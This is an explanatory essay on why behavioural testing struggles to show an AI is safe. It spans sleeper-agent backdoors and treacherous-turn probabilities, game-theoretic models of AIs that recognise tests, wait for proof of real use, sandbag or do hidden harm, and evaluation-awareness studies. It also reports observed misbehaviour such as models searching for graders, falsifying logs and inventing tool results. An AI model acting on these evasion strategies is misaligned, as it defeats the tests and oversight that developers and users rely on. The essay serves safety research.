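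Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as a program improves. In one command-and-control system, nearly 12 times as much testing made the program less than four times as reliable. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running time. A company running 5,000 copies of such a program would meet each of those faults about once a year. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the repaired program for a long time.

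### How much testing is practical?

Testing self-driving cars raises the same problem. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, estimate that clear statistical evidence of the cars' safety would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions. By the 3/n rule, showing that the cars cause fewer than one death per 100 million miles takes 300 million miles without a death.

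More common failures are much easier to study. In an exchange on a mailing list about system safety, Peter Bishop concluded from the same researchers' graph that 1 million miles would be enough to compare the cars' overall crash rate with that of human drivers. A hundred cars could cover that distance in a year. Thomas (2016) replied in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that the cars would have to meet the same range of conditions as the human drivers, and equally often. Test driving can therefore show fairly quickly whether a car has too many minor crashes, but evidence about deaths takes far longer to collect.

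The requirements for aircraft are stricter still. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a control system may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights, engineers would have to run one copy for about 1.1 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to expect a single failure.

An AI developer can shorten the test by running many copies of a frozen model at once. Butler and Finelli describe a similar time saving for a system that receives one input a month in use but can process a test input in a tenth of a second. It would need only 16 days of testing to meet the same standard. Someone still has to judge the answers, though, and Butler and Finelli warn that checking whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it.

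Butler and Finelli also assume that the chance of failure stays the same over time. If it changes, testers have to reproduce the system's condition at each age and test it again. An AI that accumulates notes for five years would need separate tests at one year, two years and so on, each with a realistic set of notes.

Regulators have sometimes responded by refusing to assume very high reliability. British guidelines for nuclear plants, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in the 10,000 times it was needed. A plant that needed greater reliability had to have separate safety systems.

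### An AI that picks its moment

All these calculations assume that a dangerous system has some chance of failing in every trial. A patient AI does not.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company's new AI has an 80% chance of being safe. It has a 15% chance of being misaligned and clumsy, in which case it has a 10% chance each month of revealing its misalignment. It has a 5% chance of being misaligned and patient, in which case it behaves perfectly until nobody can stop it. The table shows how likely the company should consider each possibility after a period in which nothing went wrong.

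| Months without a failure | Safe | Clumsy | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| 12 | 89.6% | 4.7% | 5.6% |
| 24 | 92.8% | 1.4% | 5.8% |
| 60 | 94.1% | 0.03% | 5.9% |

After five years, a clumsy AI would almost certainly have failed. That leaves a safe AI or a patient one, which had starting chances of 80 and 5 out of 100. The chance that the AI is patient is now about 5 out of 85, or 5.9%.

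More months of the same kind can't lower that figure. After each clean month, the company multiplies the probability of each type by the chance that an AI of that type would have had a clean month, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The multiplier is 0.9 for the clumsy AI and 1 for both the safe AI and the patient one, so the patient AI remains one sixteenth as likely as the safe one however long the clean record gets. The patient AI's probability even rises slightly as the clumsy AI's falls.

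The record was still useful because it cut the chance that the AI is misaligned from 20% to 5.9%. But it may have removed little of the expected harm. If a patient AI would do a hundred times as much harm as a clumsy one, screening out every clumsy AI reduces the expected harm by only about 3%.

An AI can build a long record of good behaviour without planning anything, if the trigger for its bad behaviour never comes up in routine work. For example, a "sleeper agent" model trained to misbehave on prompts set in 2024 behaved well on prompts set in 2023.

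The 5.9% figure assumes that the patient AI never gives itself away. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so each day, five clean years bring its share down to 1%. If the daily chance is 1 in 10,000, they bring it down only to 4.9%.

The record would also be stronger evidence if the AI had had real opportunities to strike. If one patient AI in five would have found a good opportunity in any given year, five quiet years would reduce the share of patient AIs to 2%. But the company would have put several cities at risk to learn this. For much of those five years, its engineers could also still have taken back control, and days on which a patient AI would have waited anyway add no evidence, however many there are.

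Years of good behaviour also do little to resolve disagreements between people who start with very different estimates. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25%, while Wheaton put the chance of deceptive alignment below 1%. If both watched the same AI behave well for five years, and neither expected a schemer to reveal itself in that time, their estimates would stay about as far apart as before.

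A new kind of test can lower the figure. If a trial with a fake opportunity to misbehave exposed half of all patient AIs and never flagged a safe one, the share of patient AIs among those that passed would fall from 5.9% to 3%. Repeating the trial might not halve the share again, because an AI that recognised the first fake may also recognise the second. Strategic models of testing are meant to capture this problem.

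### Danaher's objection

The philosopher John Danaher thinks that anyone who accepts the treacherous turn must also accept some unwelcome conclusions. If a dangerous AI would behave exactly like a safe one, no amount of good behaviour could rule out a later turn, so good behaviour seems worthless as evidence. Such an AI may also exist already and be hiding what it wants.

Danaher compares the argument to sceptical theism, a position in the philosophy of religion. Some atheists argue that a good God would not allow pointless suffering, and that much suffering looks pointless. Sceptical theists reply that God may have reasons beyond human understanding, so people's failure to see a reason is no evidence that none exists. Critics object that if any suffering might serve a hidden good, people can no longer tell whether they ought to prevent it. In Danaher's comparison, the AI's possible hidden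 aims play the same part as God's possible hidden reasons, because both let a believer set aside every observation that would normally count against the belief.

Danaher expected Bostrom, who usually reasons with probabilities, to say that a lot of good evidence should make people discount the danger heavily. He found no such qualification in Bostrom's chapter.

One reply is that a safety test shows only that the AI passes tests of that kind, which both a safe AI and a good imitator would do. The objection instead treats every test as new information about whether the AI is safe. Passing does raise the chance that the AI is safe, from 80% to 94.1% in the example with three types of AI. But confidence cannot exceed 100% minus the chance that the AI is an imitator.

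One kind of evidence can often show only so much, however much of it we collect. If a king's food taster feels well after an hour, the king can rule out fast poisons but not one that takes a day to work. Watching ten more tasters for an hour each would not help him rule out the slow poison. He can accept this and still believe that tasters are useful and that food is usually safe.

The suspicion also doesn't apply equally to every AI. A spam filter cannot take a treacherous turn, because it has no long-term goal and does not know that anyone is watching. Developers can measure how far ahead an AI plans and how well it understands its situation. Where these abilities are clearly missing, good behaviour is much better evidence of safety, although a rare trigger could still cause bad behaviour. It is harder to conclude that the abilities are missing once an AI might be able to hide them.

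The comparison with God also fails because people can study an AI's internal workings, search its training data, change how they train it or try to prove something about its design. In Anthropic's blind audit, three of four teams found the hidden objective. Suppose an inspection would detect 80% of patient AIs and never flag a safe one. If an AI passed it after five clean years, the chance that it was patient would fall from 5.9% to 1.2%, a drop that no further period of good behaviour could produce.

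Danaher's objection still applies to anyone who would also dismiss evidence from inspecting an AI's internal workings. An AI that fakes its behaviour might conceivably make those workings look innocent too, but a person who says so after every inspection holds a belief that no evidence could change. People who fear a treacherous turn can avoid this by saying before an inspection which result would lower their estimate of the risk, and by how much.

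### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

When failures do come at random, testers may not have to wait until they see one. A language model picks its words partly by chance, so a request that it refuses 9,999 times may get a harmful answer the next time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how close a model comes to failing by the chance that a request produces the harmful behaviour, which they call the request's elicitation probability.

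They estimate this probability for perhaps 1,000 requests and keep the ten highest values, because a few bad requests often account for most of the danger. They then convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). The highest scores tend to follow a straight line, so each tenfold increase in the number of requests raises the worst score by about the same amount. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events such as record floods, gives some reason to expect this. They extend the line to forecast the worst score among a much larger number of requests.

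For example, suppose the worst request in 100 produces a harmful answer 0.06% of the time, and the worst in 1,000 does so 1.1% of the time. Their scores are about −2.0 and −1.5. If the line continues, the worst request in 10,000 will score −1.0, or 6.6%, and the worst in 100,000 will score −0.5, or 19%. The developer would have reason to worry about a release to 100,000 users even if no harmful answer had appeared in the test.

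Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecasts of the worst request were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 requests to forecast misuse across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Some misses were much larger, since the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

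The researchers also tested misaligned actions by giving a model thousands of different instructions about its role, then asking it multiple-choice questions that offered it a chance to gain power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. They used a smaller sample of instructions to forecast the highest chance of a misaligned answer, and their forecasts were off by five percentage points on average. When no instruction in the smaller sample had made the model favour that answer, the average error was 14 points. They caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it would do with more freedom.

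All these forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many requests as Jones and colleagues had tested, because they needed the larger set to check the result. A company that tests a thousand requests and then serves a billion has to forecast for a million times as many. Jones and colleagues think the method could do this, but they have not shown it. They also assume that the later requests come from the same source as the tested ones.

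Another difficulty is that small probabilities take many samples to measure. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the chance of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, although a model can give the same dangerous advice in many different words. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated the chance of any harmful answer. They adjust the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, collect its answers and weight each one to correct for the change. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful answer, each copy of that answer counts as one thousandth. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than they would have by repeatedly sampling the original model, and could estimate a chance of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

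Their results show how little a single answer reveals. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked each one 10,000 times. Wording also affected the results. Rewriting one request about spreading xenophobia, while keeping much the same meaning, raised the chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%.

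Angell and colleagues then used estimates for 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%. The predictions were reliable, but they covered only a little more than twice as many requests as they were based on, and both groups came from the same 309 questions. The method also requires access to the model's weights and relies on another AI to judge which answers are harmful. That judge might miss harm caused by a capable misaligned system. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) covers cases where testers cannot see inside the model.

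*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines when the forecasts of Jones and colleagues go wrong. These forecasts hold only if the straight line continues beyond the test and the test includes the kinds of request that will turn out to be the worst. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and about three prompts in a thousand were specially designed attacks. A sample of 44 prompts usually contained no attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one.

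In another test, Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from real user conversations and forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

They propose training the model itself until the forecast is accurate, which reduced the squared error about 60-fold in the password experiment. But without a safeguard, training could improve the forecast by making the model worse. In one such run, the highest chance of leaking the password rose from 11% to more than 50%. They prevented this by blocking training changes that would raise a risk score. They still advise developers to check the model with measurements not used in training, because a model can learn to lower its score without becoming safer.

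None of this helps much against a patient AI that waits for a real opportunity. Asked a multiple-choice question about seizing power, it would choose the harmless answer almost every time, and extrapolating from its scores would predict more of the same. Jones and colleagues suggest also tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment, to see how close a model is getting to a failure. That could give warning if near misses come before the failure, but a patient AI might not have any.

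## When an AI can tell a test from real use

An AI that behaves well only during tests has to be able to tell when it is being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do, to work out how much a test proves when the AI may recognise it.

In the paper's example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and releases it only if it passes them all. Customers then use it 10,000 times. Each time, the AI can write secure code or commit a harmful act by inserting a security hole. Before testing, the company considers the AI equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. An aligned AI would always write secure code. The table shows what happens under different assumptions about a misaligned AI. Some of the figures come from applying the formulas to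 invented values.

| The misaligned AI | Chance that it passes | Harmful acts if released | Chance that an AI that passed is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| misbehaves at random 1% of the time | 1 in 23,000 | 100 | 1 in 23,000 |
| always recognises tests | 100% | 10,000 | 50% |
| never recognises tests and gets nothing from honest work | 37% | 10 | 27% |
| never recognises tests but values honest work slightly | 100% | 0 | 50% |
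| sees proof of real use 1% of the time | 100% | 100 | 50% |
| can do harm that testers don't notice | 100% | 10,000 | 50% |

The first row shows the standard calculation for random failures, which supports the common-sense argument that a dangerous AI would have slipped up in one of the tests. That argument fails in the second row, where the AI complies in every test and misbehaves in every real use. The company learns nothing about the AI's aims from these tests. It does learn something about the AI's abilities, because solving a hard problem shows that the AI can do it, although a failure may be deliberate.

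### An AI that cannot tell the difference

Suppose the tests look exactly like real use and the AI does not remember earlier ones. It then has to pick a single rate of misbehaviour, p, for both. A harmful act in real use is worth 1 to it, while honest work and not being released are both worth 0. Its expected payoff is

(1 − p)^1000 × 10,000p,

which is its chance of passing times the number of harmful acts afterwards. A higher p means more harmful acts if the company releases the AI, but makes release less likely. The two effects balance at p = 1/1001. At that rate the AI has a 37% chance of passing, and it commits about ten harmful acts if it does.

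With 10,000 tests, the AI would lower its rate of harmful acts to about 1 in 10,000. It would still pass 37% of the time but commit only one such act. The extra tests would restrain the AI without making the company more likely to catch it.

The result changes if the AI gets even a little value from honest work. Let u be the value of one honest use, where a harmful act is worth 1. Suppose the AI always complies and is considering misbehaving in a tiny fraction, e, of cases. It would gain e(1 − u) per use, but it would have a chance of about 1,000e of failing a test and losing the u it would have got from each use. Misbehaving is worthwhile only if 1 − u is greater than 1,000u, or u is below 1/1001. An AI that values an honest use at more than about a thousandth of a harmful act therefore never misbehaves, although it is still misaligned.

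If honest work is slightly unpleasant for the AI instead, with u at −0.01, its best rate of misbehaviour is about 1.1%, which gives it about a 1 in 57,000 chance of passing the tests. So a very small difference in the AI's preferences determines whether it behaves perfectly or almost certainly fails, and no company could measure those preferences that precisely.

The model also counts every harmful act equally, but a late catastrophe takes only one. In a variation where the AI gains only from its first success, its best rate of harmful acts is about 1 in 4,200. It then has a 79% chance of passing the tests and, if it passes, a 91% chance of causing the catastrophe within 10,000 uses, so the overall chance of catastrophe is 72%. To bring this down to 25%, the company would need to run as many tests as there will be real uses.

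### Waiting for proof

Few tests copy real use perfectly. The grid AI might recognise a real storm because its sensors, the news and complaints from thousands of customers all agree in more detail than any tester could invent. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) analyses an AI that usually cannot tell whether it is being tested but occasionally sees proof.

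This AI can comply whenever it is unsure and misbehave only when it has proof of real use. It then passes every test, so more tests would reveal nothing. Waiting can be the better strategy even if proof is very rare, because misbehaving while unsure would risk losing later chances to misbehave safely. If the AI faces 1,000 tests, can't recognize any of them as tests, and gains nothing from honest work, then by their formula it does best by always waiting, as long as proof appears in at least one in 1,001 real uses.

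Extra tests can even make the AI harder to catch. Suppose the AI sees proof that it is in real use only once in 10,000 uses. With 1,000 tests, it gains too little by waiting for proof, so it sometimes risks a harmful act without it, and it fails a test 59% of the time. With 10,000 tests, that risk is too high, so the AI waits for proof and never fails a test. It then commits about one harmful act after release instead of ten, but the company loses its chance to find out what the AI wants.

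More tests do help if most of them are easy to recognize as tests and real use rarely shows clear signs of being real. An AI that sees no sign of a test will then conclude that it is probably in real use and misbehave. The few convincing tests will catch this misbehavior, and a larger batch contains more of them.

Chen and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result. If every sign of real use also sometimes appears in tests, a company that runs enough tests will almost certainly catch a misaligned AI, provided the AI prefers not being released to doing honest work. Developers therefore have good reason to plant fake signs of real use in some of their tests. They can fake a headline or a customer's complaint, but faking control of a national power grid is much harder if the AI can check whether the power went out.

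An AI that remembers its tests poses a different problem, because it can tell how long people have been testing it, for example from five years of notes. The company could choose the number of tests at random so that the AI can't predict when they will end. If every number from 0 to 99 is equally likely, a misaligned AI does best to misbehave immediately, and there is a 99% chance that it will be in a test when it does.

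The drawback is that one time in a hundred the company has to release an untested AI. If it has not bound itself in advance, it will be tempted to test that AI anyway. The AI can then comply until it has passed the longest series of tests the company would ever run. Chen and colleagues show that without a binding commitment, the company in their model can do no better by testing an AI that remembers than by relying on what it believed at the start.

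### Harm that testers miss

Testers can only act on harm they recognise. Kovařík and colleagues therefore give the AI a third option, doing harm that people overlook or take for an honest mistake. The grid AI might buy slightly too little reserve power every day, which would look like cautious spending or a poor forecast. Hidden harm is worth less to a misaligned AI than open harm but more than honest work, so the AI never chooses honest work. If hidden harm is worth more than about a thousandth as much as open harm, the earlier calculation implies that the AI never does open harm either, so it passes every test and does hidden harm in every use.

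An AI can also hide its abilities by failing a test on purpose, but a weaker AI cannot fake a success. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) argue that a company should use test results to decide how much freedom to give an AI if more capable models tend to be better aligned. A good result is then evidence of good aims, and a weak, misaligned model cannot produce one. If more capable models tend to be worse aligned, the company would want to restrict the models that do well, so those models would do badly on purpose. The company's best option is then to give every model the same permissions.

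Kovařík and colleagues warn that people may put too much trust in simple models like theirs. They hope companies will use game theory to check their safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm. Some people expect companies to build tests that no AI can recognise. Others think all testing will fail against a superintelligent AI and that working on tests creates a false sense of safety. Kovařík and colleagues consider both views unproven. Better AIs will help people write realistic tests, but they will also be better at recognising them, and nobody knows which ability will grow faster.

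### How well do current models recognise tests?

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of tests and real use and asked which was which. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each family of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest did best. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

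The scores depend partly on how researchers measure them. Every model was more likely to judge work to be real use if Claude Opus 4.5 had done it than if another model had, so a study's results depend on where its real conversations come from. Questions chosen to suit one model lowered another's score by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues regard their scores as an upper limit, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. But a model could hide this skill by answering wrongly on purpose, and nobody has ruled that out.

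An average score also doesn't show whether a model can ever be nearly certain that it is in real use. A score of 0.85 might come from weak hints in every conversation or from unmistakable signs in a few. Only unmistakable signs would be of much use to an AI waiting to misbehave until it was safe. If it acted on a sign that also appeared in one test in a hundred, a run of 1,000 tests would almost certainly catch it. Researchers could measure the share of real conversations a model can identify while mistaking fewer than one test in 1,000 for real use.

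### When models say that they are being tested

Models sometimes write in their chain of thought that they may be in a test. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AIs for deception, followed a model through an experimental stage of o3's training, before it had any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo, reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that the model regularly searched its files for the program that would grade it.

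*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by OpenAI and Apollo, examines what caused the rise. This stage of training contained no alignment tests, so the model had not simply learned to recognise them from practice. Longer reasoning did not explain the rise either. In one test, the researchers told the model that it was in an evaluation and that a high score would block its release, and it reasoned more about the evaluation as training went on. When they said that a low score would block its release, there was no such increase.

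In real use, models rarely write about how someone might grade or monitor them. OpenAI confirmed such reasoning in about 1 in 10,000 of its staff's conversations with its coding agent Codex, and in about 3 in 10,000 ChatGPT replies. None of the confirmed cases showed a model recognising that it was in real use, as an AI waiting for real use to misbehave would have to. That is mildly reassuring, but it covers only what the models wrote down.

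Rates in tests vary widely. The LessWrong post *where we are on evaluation awareness* gives 10 to 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 1 to 3% for earlier models. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo found 43% for an early version of GPT-5.5 and 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), the rate stayed below 5% under every condition for 11 of 15 models. These figures come from different tests, so they don't show a trend. Even the drop between the two OpenAI models could mean that the newer one recognises fewer tests or only that it mentions them less often.

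A model's failure to mention that it is being tested is poor evidence that it hasn't noticed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six models whose weights are public. In every one, a simple detector could use the network's activations to distinguish tests from ordinary conversations, though far from perfectly. Some of the detector's success may reflect the difference in style between a benchmark question and a chat. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it thought it was in a test. The strength of the internal signal hardly predicted which answers would mention a test, but when the researchers strengthened the signal, the models mentioned tests more often.

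Heidari and colleagues report that an outside organisation declined to assess the alignment of a leading model because the model's output so often stated that it was being tested. That was probably the right decision, but evaluators can make it only when a model's output shows that it has recognised a test. The LessWrong post reports that Anthropic's Mythos model acted as though it had recognised a test, but its chain of thought showed no trace of this.

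### Does it change what they do?

In one test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet read that a high biology score would prevent its release. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce its reasoning. It planned to give some wrong answers, then suspected that the test was really about its ethics and gave the right ones. Anyone who saw only the answers would have concluded that the model was honest.

Experiments that change a model's reasoning suggest that this was not an isolated case. Hobbhahn describes how Apollo and OpenAI removed the passages in which a model suspected a test, and the model then took covert, forbidden actions more often. It took fewer such actions when the researchers inserted similar passages into reasoning that had none. When Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that respond to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.

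Some studies have found that models behave much the same when they think they are being watched or tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one that compared how often 25 models obeyed harmful requests when they thought their developers were watching and when they did not. The rates differed by more than one percentage point in only five models. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found little difference in behaviour between models that say they are in a test and those that don't. But a study by Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute, summarised by Bharadwaj, found that newer public models mention tests more often and that this makes them look safer than they are.

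Some of the disagreement may come from treating every suspicion of a test as the same. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that the model Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it believed the test was of its ability to follow instructions than when it believed the test was of its limits. Li and colleagues point out that a model may also behave worse in a test because it realises that nothing it does there has real consequences. If some models behave better and others worse, an average over all of them could show almost no effect.

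Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it should therefore be measured separately. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only weak links between recognising tests and behaving differently in them, although it studied behaviour in depth in just one model. Current models can often recognise tests, and some sometimes change their behaviour as a result. None of these studies found a model that used its ability to recognise tests to wait for a chance to do harm.

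Developers can try to make tests more convincing by, for example, replaying real conversations or simulating a whole working environment, but realism is not always enough. Hobbhahn describes a test that required OpenAI's o4-mini to believe it had a successor. The model would accept only GPT-5 as the next model, so Apollo had to rebuild the scenario to match.

Training a model to stop writing about tests is riskier. OpenAI compared o3 before and after the rest of its training in a scenario where the model could falsify a log. Reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the model acquired better motives or only stopped writing down its reasoning. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside testers need to see inside models because behavioural tests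 alone are becoming less reliable.

### The comparison with emissions cheating

Volkswagen's cars had software that made them run cleaner in the laboratory than on the road. The law calls such software a defeat device, and *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) applies the term to AI. Under the paper's definition, a defeat device must detect tests, secretly switch to different behaviour, and produce better results in tests than in real use. A chatbot that openly refuses a request because it looks like a test has no defeat device, since it hides nothing.

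Developers can produce an AI that behaves differently in tests without meaning to. Kovařík and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers bred digital organisms and weeded out those that copied themselves too fast, but measured copying speed only in certain periods. The organisms evolved to copy themselves slowly in those periods and fast the rest of the time, without understanding anything. Ferrara thinks ordinary training can do the same to an AI, because it rewards good results wherever developers measure them.

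He suggests looking for defeat devices by varying one possible clue at a time, such as the wording of a request or signs that someone is watching, and checking whether the AI's behaviour changes sharply. This could work well against an AI that reacts to simple clues. But an AI that waits for proof of real use would behave well in every variation, unless testers happened to produce something it accepted as proof.

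Volkswagen's cars also cheated from their first day on the road, so anyone who measured their exhaust there could discover the cheating. An AI that behaved well for five years of real use would show no difference between tests and real use during those years, and would meet the third part of the definition only once it had done the damage. HP's printers are a closer match to such an AI. Kovařík and colleagues report that the printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing and began to reject them several months after a software update. HP had programmed the delay, which made the change harder to detect.

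Ferrara chose a legal term partly because it implies that someone has broken a rule. The term fits when a company knowingly submits one version of a product for testing and sells another. It is harder to apply when the behaviour arose in training without the developer's knowledge. Investigators could look for the people who wrote Volkswagen's software, but a neural network may contain no separate code that anyone wrote to detect tests.

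The comparison also leaves out any AI that can turn dangerous without recognising a test. Ferrara excludes systems that merely do worse in unfamiliar situations. If the grid AI caused the January blackout because its notes had drifted, or because it had never operated in such a frost, a search for a defeat device would have found nothing.

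## Replaying past conversations to forecast a new model's behaviour

Testers can make a test hard for a model to recognise by building it from real conversations. OpenAI does this with deployment simulation, in which an unreleased model answers messages that people sent to an older one. The company announced the method in June 2026 in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* and described it in detail in a research paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Unlike most safety tests, the method produces a forecast that the company can check against what happens after release.

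Suppose a user asked ChatGPT to plan a trip, got an itinerary and then asked whether the museum opens on Mondays. The researchers pick that question at random from recent conversations, after software has removed identifying information. They delete everything after the question, and the new model writes the next reply.

Another AI searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before. The researchers add any they find to their list, write fixed instructions for an AI grader to recognise each kind, and count how often each occurs. If 20 in 100,000 replayed replies contain a false claim about a tool, they forecast the same rate after release and freeze that forecast. Once the model is in use, they run the same grader on real conversations. They check whether their list missed any important kind of misbehaviour, whether they correctly predicted which known kinds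 would become more or less common, and how close the predicted rates were to the real ones.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4 the researchers forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden or harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The study excluded business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the results describe ordinary chat better than work in which an AI acts on its own.

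### How good were the forecasts?

The table shows seven of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Claiming to have finished unfinished work | 256 | 281 | 259 |
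| Encouraging emotional dependence | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Presenting as fact what it had reasoned was untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In the first row, the replay correctly showed that false claims about tools would triple. The last row covers "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The replay suggested that this habit had nearly vanished, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Across all its forecasts, OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold.

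The researchers compared their method with the "challenging prompts" that OpenAI already used before releases, a collection of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. For forbidden content whose real rate had changed by at least half, the replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts.

Those percentages represent 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13. Three of the older method's six misses were ties on extremist content, where its challenging prompts had produced no violations from any of the models and so predicted no change. In the other ten cases, the replay was right nine times and the challenging prompts seven. The comparison also leaves out categories that changed little, and a company cannot know before release which those will be. With them included, the replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and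 the challenging prompts in 16.

Across 60 pairs of a category and a release, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and any sensible guess would reflect that. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts, compared with about 0.87 for simply repeating GPT-5.2's rates.

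The replay came closer than that simple guess in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories that changed by at least half, but in only three of the nine that didn't. A developer might reasonably use the replay as a warning of large changes and distrust the small changes it predicts.

The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and they registered a new set on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the real outcomes. The published results use the April forecasts, which beat the challenging prompts by a margin that would arise by chance about 5% of the time. The researchers don't count this as confirmation, because they corrected errors in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. The March forecasts, the only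 ones made before release, did not clearly beat either alternative.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the replay differs from the real service, or because people ask the new model for different things. To separate these causes, the researchers later had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the model's real rates of misbehaviour, but the replay did not, and this mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors. If the replay had matched the real service, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

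The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that ran the replays and the software that ran ChatGPT, which they say they have since corrected. This is fairly good news for OpenAI, since engineers can fix a mismatch in their own software more easily than they can predict what users will want. But the 2.5-fold figure comes from only one release, which came a few months after its predecessor, and people used both in much the same way.

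The automated audit has found one new kind of misbehaviour, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The audit was run on a replay for that model only after its release, but it would have found the behaviour beforehand. Calculator hacking was fairly common, and it was the only new misalignment in ChatGPT traffic that the researchers knew of in this period. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. The researchers conclude that no new kind of misalignment occurs in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies, assuming that the audit would detect anything that appeared ten times.

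### Does the model know that it is a replay?

Replayed conversations should be hard to recognise as tests because almost everything in them is real. To check this, the researchers gave separate copies of GPT-5.2 complete records of its work and asked whether each came from a test. The copies labelled 98.9 to 100% of traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of replays. The traditional evaluations had obvious signs of being tests, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

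Similarly, GPT-5.2's own reasoning mentioned possible alignment testing in 1.2 to 26.8% of runs on alignment tests, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. On every measure of this kind, the rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

Replays help with the problem of an AI that waits for proof of real use, mainly because they contain real users' typing errors, half-finished thoughts and pasted documents. In theory, developers can catch such an AI if every sign of real use also appears in tests. An AI that treated any of these details as proof would sometimes act on it in a replay. But replayed chats rarely contain anything worth betraying people for.

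The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* summed up these results by saying that the models don't notice they are being tested. That was a fair description of GPT-5.2 in ordinary chat, but it is less accurate for newer models that use tools.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

A chatbot's reply can consist of text alone, but a coding agent may read files, run programs and send network requests hundreds of times before it finishes, and its behaviour depends on the results. The developer can't recreate all the outside systems as they were during the original conversation, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test was meant to predict.

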